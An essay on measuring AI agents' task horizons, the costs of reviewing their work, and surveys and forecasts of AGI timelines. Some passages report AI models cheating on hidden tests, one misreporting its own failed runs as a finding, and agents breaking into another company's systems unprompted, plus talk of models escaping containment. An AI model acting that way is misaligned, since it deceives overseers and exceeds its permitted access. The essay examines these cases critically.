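GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two values give a β of about 0.81, which determines the rest of the table.

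| Success rate needed | Longest task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

The last row is an extrapolation. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Whatever the exact figure, an agent with a 50% horizon of hours may be dependable only for tasks of a minute or less.

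METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon. If so, the 99% horizon would take about ten doublings to grow from 30 seconds to an eight-hour day. Counting from GPT-5's release, it would reach that length around the end of 2028 if it doubled about every four months, the recent pace, or in 2031 if it doubled every seven, the long-run pace. Someone who fully accepts METR's trend can therefore still expect people to keep checking agents' work for years.

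Agents' failures also cluster in particular tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that can identify which of its tasks the agent always completes can rely on it for those, even though its average success rate is poor.

### The latest readings and their critics

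In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the best model's 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). On 20 November METR published new measurements on longer, more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

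The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a note on its own methods, METR (2026) recalculated the model's results as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. The human times are rough too. A researcher's estimate of a task's length has about a one in five chance of being off by more than a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

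Some steps on the chart also require less improvement than others of the same size. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some earlier progress look more impressive than it was, but it cannot explain the gains of recent models, which are well past the 30-minute mark.

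Cheating is a newer difficulty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited information about the hidden tests instead of doing the task as intended. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. R&D World reports that excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

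The most important criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of agents. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from the trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's 80% horizon for real work was about 12 minutes. Naam converted scores on another index into horizons, so these figures are not METR's own measurements. An 80% horizon is also a harsh measure of real work. If a quarter of requests are impossible because the data are missing or the request makes no sense, even a perfect worker would never reach 80%.

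OpenAI's data are less bleak at lower success rates. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents that help with the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A horizon of a little under three hours is still far short of a working week. The agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

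METR's new tasks show where some of the difference comes from. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers use automatic checks to train models on code, but no such check can determine whether an evaluation is worth running.

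### The programmers who thought they were faster

To test AI on real work in early 2025, METR recruited 16 programmers from large open-source projects, each with at least five years on the project and moderate experience with AI tools, according to DX's *METR’s study on how AI affects developer productivity*. The programmers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers believed it had made them faster.

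The trial's result differs from the time horizon partly because these programmers knew their code very well, so an assistant without that knowledge had less to offer them. In METR's time-horizon tests, contractors and agents both start without knowing the code. The trial covered one kind of expert using the tools of early 2025, so it is not good evidence about programmers in general. Its more lasting result is that people can misjudge even whether AI is saving them time, which is a reason to be careful with any survey of how much it helps.

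METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Returning participants took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a possible slowdown. According to *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), people wrongly cite the first estimate as proof of an 18% boost.

The follow-up failed because programmers had come to depend on AI. Fewer would take part in a study that made them do half their work without it, even at $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR thinks its estimate of the speedup is probably too low. METR believes AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier,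 but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

### Work that a colleague would accept

Epoch AI tested agents on jobs its own staff do, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. The graders used the standards they apply to human employees, broken down into a list of requirements. In October 2026, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

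Work that meets 65% of a task's requirements may be less than 65% done, because the unmet requirements may be the hardest. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who read only the conclusion would probably have believed it. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

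A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% again, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. A company that chose between them by benchmark score would have missed this gap. Models tended to settle for their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better human work, so it is risky to have them check their own work.

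No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch had already removed one, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, models will always fail most of the remaining ones, so the list of removed tasks may be a better measure of progress than the average score.

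An agent that flags what it cannot answer is much easier to use, and leading models differ greatly in how often they guess instead. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer a factual question correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

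If two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, one that guesses at Astra's rate of 59% would give about 24 wrong answers to the other 40, and one that guesses at Argon's rate of 4% would give fewer than two. The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, and a model could lower it by refusing too often. But the difference between the two rates suggests that confident falsehood is not a fixed property of language models.

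### Whether to use an agent

Suppose a person does a task for $100 and makes an error 2% of the time. An agent costs $5 and makes an error 10% of the time, but a $20 review catches four in five of its errors, which lowers its error rate to 2%. If each remaining error does H dollars of harm, the expected cost per task is the price of the work plus the error rate times H.

| | Expected cost | H = $100 | H = $1,000 | H = $10,000 |
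|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $100 + 0.02H | $102 | $120 | $300 |
| Agent alone | $5 + 0.1H | $15 | $105 | $1,005 |
| Agent with review | $25 + 0.02H | $27 | $45 | $225 |
| Person with review | $120 + 0.004H | $120 | $124 | $160 |

The agent needs no review when an error does less than $250 of harm. Above that, the agent with review costs $75 less than a person without review, and the gap stays the same however much harm an error does because their error rates are equal. If the person's work is reviewed too, and the reviewer also catches four in five of the person's errors, the person with review becomes the cheapest choice once an error does more than about $5,900 of harm.

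These results depend heavily on how good the reviewer is. If the reviewer caught only half the agent's errors, and each missed error did $10,000 of harm, the reviewed agent would cost $525 a task, far more than the person alone. The reviewer has to catch 72.5% of the errors for the two to cost the same. Companies seldom know their reviewers' catch rate, and it can be low, as it was for the radiologists who overlooked cancers that their software had missed. A company could measure it by slipping known errors into a sample of the work. The agent's price matters less, since the reviewed agent remains cheaper than the unreviewed person until the agent costs $80 a task. But heavier use can cost far more, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers' coding agents cost $23,000 a day.

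The best row in the table depends on prices, error rates and harm, which the company can estimate today. None of these depends on whether language models lead to AGI, so LeCun and Kokotajlo could agree on the best row. If a new model cuts the agent's error rate to 1%, the agent alone costs $15 when an error does $1,000 of harm, and the company can change its choice the same week.

### Decisions that need a forecast

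Expectations about future AI do matter for choices that are harder to reverse, such as whether to train employees. Suppose training an employee costs $50,000 and the skill then brings in $20,000 a year, so the training pays for itself after two and a half years. An employer who expects agents to take over the work in two years would expect to lose money on the training, while one who expects that to take ten years would expect to profit, even if both agree about what agents can do now. This calculation leaves out the risk of stopping training because of a wrong forecast. Good reviewers have usually done the work themselves, so a company that stops training beginners may later have nobody to check its agents.

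Long contracts involve a similar bet. A company might sign up for five years of reviewed agent work at $25 a task, only for an agent that costs $5 a task and makes errors 1% of the time to appear after one year. If each error does $1,000 of harm, the company will keep paying $45 a task, including expected harm, when it could have paid $15. A shorter contract may cost more per task, but the company has less need to guess how soon better agents will appear.

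Safeguards that are built before models gain a dangerous ability depend most on forecasts. If a laboratory needs two years to build secure test environments, and its models become able to escape the existing ones in one, it will have no reliable way to contain them for a year. Building early wastes some money if the ability comes late. The laboratory needs a forecast of that particular ability rather than of AGI.

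### What the word "tool" can hide

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during the July 2026 evaluation without being told to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluators would score them.

People usually expect a faulty tool to do less than it should, but an agent can also do things nobody asked for, because it chooses its own steps towards a goal. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tests was a milder case of this.

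The word "imperfect" can mislead in a similar way, because it suggests weakness. Reliability and capability are separate, so a system can be too unreliable to plan a sound experiment yet capable enough to get into another company's computers. Making such a system more reliable does not necessarily make it safer. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much harm each time, the expected harm is five times as great.

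The table of costs has the same gap, since H covers only the harm from a wrong answer. Suppose that in one task out of 100,000, an agent with wide access also does $10 million of damage elsewhere. That adds an average of $100 to the cost of each task, more than the $75 that the reviewed agent saved. A review of the finished work may not catch the damage, because the answer itself can be good. A short trial wouldn't reveal the risk either, because a company would need about 300,000 tasks without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. If the damage falls on someone else, the company may not count it unless the law or an insurer makes it pay.

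Those who prefer the word "tool" can rightly reply that people have long used dangerous tools under strict rules, and that the word keeps responsibility with the company that runs the system. But the barriers around a capable agent, unlike the guard on a chainsaw, may have to withstand the agent's own attempts to get around them.

Someone who approves an agent's finished report controls whether the company uses it, but not what the agent did while preparing it. Controlling the agent's actions requires setting up, before it starts, the access limits and automatic stops that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

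## Surveys of researchers and forecasts checked against events

Employers deciding whether to train staff, and governments deciding how soon to prepare for AGI, often rely on surveys of AI researchers. The result sceptics quote most comes from a survey of 475 people published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Over the next 18 months, AI improved faster than nearly all forecasters had expected. That doesn't refute the 76%, because their answer was about a method rather than the speed of progress.

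### What the AAAI respondents doubted

About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research, and a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on robots and other AI with a body. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in this range, the 76% is based on roughly 150 to 260 people, who may have been those with the strongest opinions.

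News sites changed the survey's wording. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* described doubts about adding more computing power and data to current models. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* said hundreds of researchers thought the field was pursuing AGI "the wrong way". TechSpot's version is close to the original, but hardly anyone relies in practice on the claim it concerns, that scale alone is enough. Gizmodo's version would support the much stronger claim that language models are a detour. But a respondent could consistently have answered "unlikely" while expecting better data, more reinforcement learning and better harnesses to produce AGI by 2030, or while expecting a new idea to arrive the following year.

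Another answer is better evidence that many researchers thought something was missing. AAAI asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques AI would need to reach human-level reasoning, and 62% of those who replied said at least half. They answered before language models won gold at the mathematical olympiad without symbolic tools. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% of respondents put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Such preferences can influence a forecast, though the survey can't show whether they did.

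### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes a larger survey, from October 2023. It drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. The table gives the years in which the combined answers reached a 50% chance, along with the results of two earlier surveys in the series.

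| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Both questions contain the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so neither date should include the years that firms take to buy and install the machines. Economic deployment therefore can't explain the gap, although Sarma and colleagues write that the estimate for occupations is about deployment as well as ability.

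The date for occupations should not be later. Once machines can do every task that a surgeon does, they can do the surgeon's job. The definition for occupations is, if anything, easier to meet, since it requires only that suitable machines "could be built". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which presented the 2016 survey, called the two questions "logically similar".

Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the people asked about every task were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about every occupation first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This exercise probably made them concentrate on the hardest cases, while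 people asked about "every task" may have pictured typical ones.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI could do 90% of human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50. This gap suggests that someone who reads "every task" loosely, as "nearly every task", could give a date decades earlier than someone who reads it strictly. People at the conference devoted to human-level AI expected faster progress than the others and were more certain about it.

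Even the format of the answer can double the number of years in a forecast. Half of the participants in the 2023 survey named the years by which they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that can do every task, a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. People with settled beliefs would give the same forecast in either format.

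Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning the answers into one date requires further choices. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves. Suppose three researchers give chances of 95%, 45% and 40% that AGI will arrive by 2050. The average is 60%, so the headline date falls before 2050, even though two of the three think AGI will probably not arrive by then.

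Researchers can also make mistakes when reporting survey answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which presents its panel of experts and other forecasters in *Introducing LEAP*, had to correct one such mistake. Panelists had estimated what share of the panel would give a certain answer, and the institute had presented these shares as probabilities. But a panelist who is sure that 30% of colleagues will say yes may personally think that yes is almost certainly wrong.

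Together these effects can move a date by decades, so 2047 and 2116 mean little as dates. Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative. The forecast date for AI doing every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that an average can shift because different people are answering. Grace and colleagues added four publication venues in 2023, but researchers from the original two held very similar opinions to the full group. Much of the shift therefore probably came from researchers changing their minds after the release of ChatGPT.

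### What the 2026 panel meant by 2050

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives newer dates, from a survey in April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

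Panelists gave these dates for when they expected most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, assuming that this happens before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. A rough calculation combining the medians gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). Without the assumption, an even chance would come in the late 2050s.

That is later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047, even though the earlier target included surgery, wiring a house and all other physical work, and the later panel had seen over two more years of rapid progress. The surveys have different rules on cost and on who has to agree, so they can't be compared exactly. Quoting them side by side as "expert forecasts of AGI" mixes different events and different experts.

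### Who was too slow

Forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet, but many shorter-term ones can. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of these forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

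Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts for the end of 2025 from a different group, made up of 421 people. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030. The table combines results from both reviews. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Cybench uses security contests, and OSWorld uses simple tasks on a computer.

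| Subject of the forecast | Who made it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's group | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's group | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's group | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's group | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's group | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
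| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's group | 2% | about 0.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
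| A famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd made his two benchmark forecasts in August 2025, and both were higher than the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. But Epoch AI's group had predicted many months earlier that FrontierMath scores would reach 40% by the end of 2025, so more recent information did not guarantee a better forecast. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

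The mathematics forecast was the worst. The median date in a survey of more than 1,000 researchers was 2054, 28 years after the OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. Todd himself gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

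Todd's review is biased, almost unavoidably, toward finding that forecasts were too slow. By October 2026, events could already have overtaken a forecast for the end of the year, but it was too early to show that most such forecasts were too fast. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may still turn out too high. The misses are also less independent than their number suggests. The unexpectedly faster progress that began in 2024 raised scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together, so a forecaster who missed it would have been wrong about all three.

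### Did scepticism cause the low forecasts?

People might have forecast slow progress because they saw AI as an imperfect tool whose faults would last. The mathematics forecasts fit this explanation best. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. One would expect that order if AI systems were fluent but couldn't reason. Todd also says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

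Thinking of AI as a weak tool doesn't explain most of the other errors so well, because enthusiasts made them too. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he still expected slower progress than occurred. Three-quarters of Epoch AI's group gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. People with that view don't think of AI as a weak tool, but the group's median revenue forecast was about half the true figure.

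Todd blames two technical mistakes instead. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a test scored in percentages. At the low end, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so steady progress produces growing gains in percentage points.

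FrontierMath scores show how measuring progress in percentage points can mislead a forecaster. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so a better measure is the odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% a year later, which is five doublings of the odds. By September 2026 it had reached 94%, another four and a half doublings in nine months. A forecaster who thought in points would have seen a sudden leap, because the second rise added 53 points and the first only 39, but the pace in odds increased only a little.

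The 2026 panel also forecast slower progress than the trend implied. When the survey began, the best model could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success. Reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings, or 17 months at METR's long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, putting it in September 2027. The median superforecaster predicted 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Panelists also expected the best result at the end of 2026 to be between 3 and 3.5 hours, but a model reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. Some panelists may have known the trend and expected it to slow, but it had not slowed by May.

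A simple extrapolation did better at predicting AI's forecasting ability. ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters using a variant of the Brier score. The basic Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best model's score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year but was still 0.017 worse than the superforecasters'. Extending the trend linearly gave a parity date of November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

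The gap had probably closed by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That was four months earlier than extrapolated, but well inside the interval. Good Judgment, the company that organises superforecasters, disputes what parity means here. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the test left out the discussion and updating that superforecasters normally rely on, and that teams consistently beat individuals. The objection limits what the result means for people who use forecasts, but the extrapolation was about the benchmark as it stood.

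Epoch AI's group underestimated revenue partly because it worked from an old figure of $4.7 billion, when the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many in the group expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was still too low because customers' spending grew almost fivefold.

These causes can overlap, since someone who believes that models can't reason may not extrapolate their scores on a reasoning test. In Epoch AI's group, some of the people who underestimated Cybench wrote that it would be hard and did not look at past scores. They may have neglected the trend, or they may have thought it was irrelevant because of what they believed about AI's limits. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability, which is a separate cause.

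An experiment could separate the two main explanations. Researchers would randomly assign forecasters to four groups. One would read a description of AI as a useful tool with inherent faults, another would see a chart of past scores, a third would get both, and the fourth would get neither. All would then forecast results due within a year. If the description lowered forecasts, scepticism would be a cause. If the chart raised them, neglect of the trend would be too. If the chart had little effect on people who had also read the description, scepticism would be leading them to dismiss the data.

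An easier test could use the more than 460,000 words that experts wrote to explain their forecasts in the first three surveys of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Researchers could mark which explanations mention lasting faults and which mention past trends, then compare the later errors. This would show whether sceptical explanations accompany forecasts of slower progress, but it would not prove what caused an error, because people may give reasons they thought of afterwards.

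### Why benchmark forecasts don't validate AGI dates

In Epoch AI's results, people who expected machines able to do every task by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Their accuracy on benchmarks therefore gives little reason to trust one group's AGI dates over the other's.

People who agree on every benchmark can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. A score of 94% on FrontierMath can't settle that disagreement. Evidence about whether AI can take over whole jobs would be more useful, but the most accurate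 benchmark forecasters have no proven skill in predicting whether it can.

A badly wrong forecast can still undermine an AGI date that relied on it. Anyone who put AGI after 2050 because they thought AI would need until then to solve a famous mathematics problem no longer has that reason. But many people's long-range views seem only loosely connected to particular abilities. The median forecast for solving such a problem was 2054, which is later than the 2047 that researchers gave a year earlier for AI being able to do every task, which should include solving it.

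The panel's broader expectations have changed little so far. The Forecasting Research Institute twice asked panel members to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026. The second survey ended before the main mathematical breakthroughs, so the next one will better test how much such results change expectations of AI's effect on society.

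### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of AGI can change when the event happens. Sarma and colleagues treat this as one of the basic limits on forecasting AI. The most direct effect is through investment, because investors who believe AGI is near pay for more chips, which speed up research.

By Genewein and colleagues' estimates, effective computation grows about 11-fold a year, but would grow only 4.5-fold if investors stopped increasing their spending. If each doubling of computation improves ability by the same amount, progress would then continue at about 62% of its present pace (ln 4.5 / ln 11.25). The true figure could be lower, because researchers also need computation to find better algorithms. A widely believed forecast of stagnation could therefore cause part of the slowdown by discouraging investment, even if the technology had not reached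 any limit.

This makes investment risky to use as evidence for a forecast. Sarma and colleagues regard it as informative because investors are betting their own money. But if investors rely on published forecasts, and forecasters then cite the investment, both may be repeating the same guess. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI report, considers the vast investment in scaling misplaced, according to TechSpot.

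Heavy spending on AI is also weaker evidence of confidence in AGI than it seems. If AGI would be worth $10 trillion to the companies that build it, a 3% chance of success would cover $300 billion of spending, even if the investment earned nothing else. The same chips also run products that people already pay for, so an investor could agree with the 76% in AAAI's survey and still buy the chips.

Policy can work in the opposite direction. In the update that moved their forecast to 2027, Lifland and colleagues also called for an industry-wide pause. If governments imposed one and no superhuman AI researcher appeared by 2028, critics could say that the forecast was wrong, and the forecasters could say that it had prevented the event. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to state how their dates would change under different decisions about investment, strategy and diplomacy, so that such forecasts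 are useful and can be scored. A forecaster might give one date with a pause and another without one, and people would score only the forecast whose condition came true.

Sarma and colleagues also suggest choosing in advance which observations should make governments rethink their assumptions. Their examples include AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. In late 2026 AI was still below both thresholds. GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about one working week, and 26% of research at Anthropic was automated. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling at its recent pace, it could reach two weeks by spring 2027. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments would be too slow for changes at this speed.
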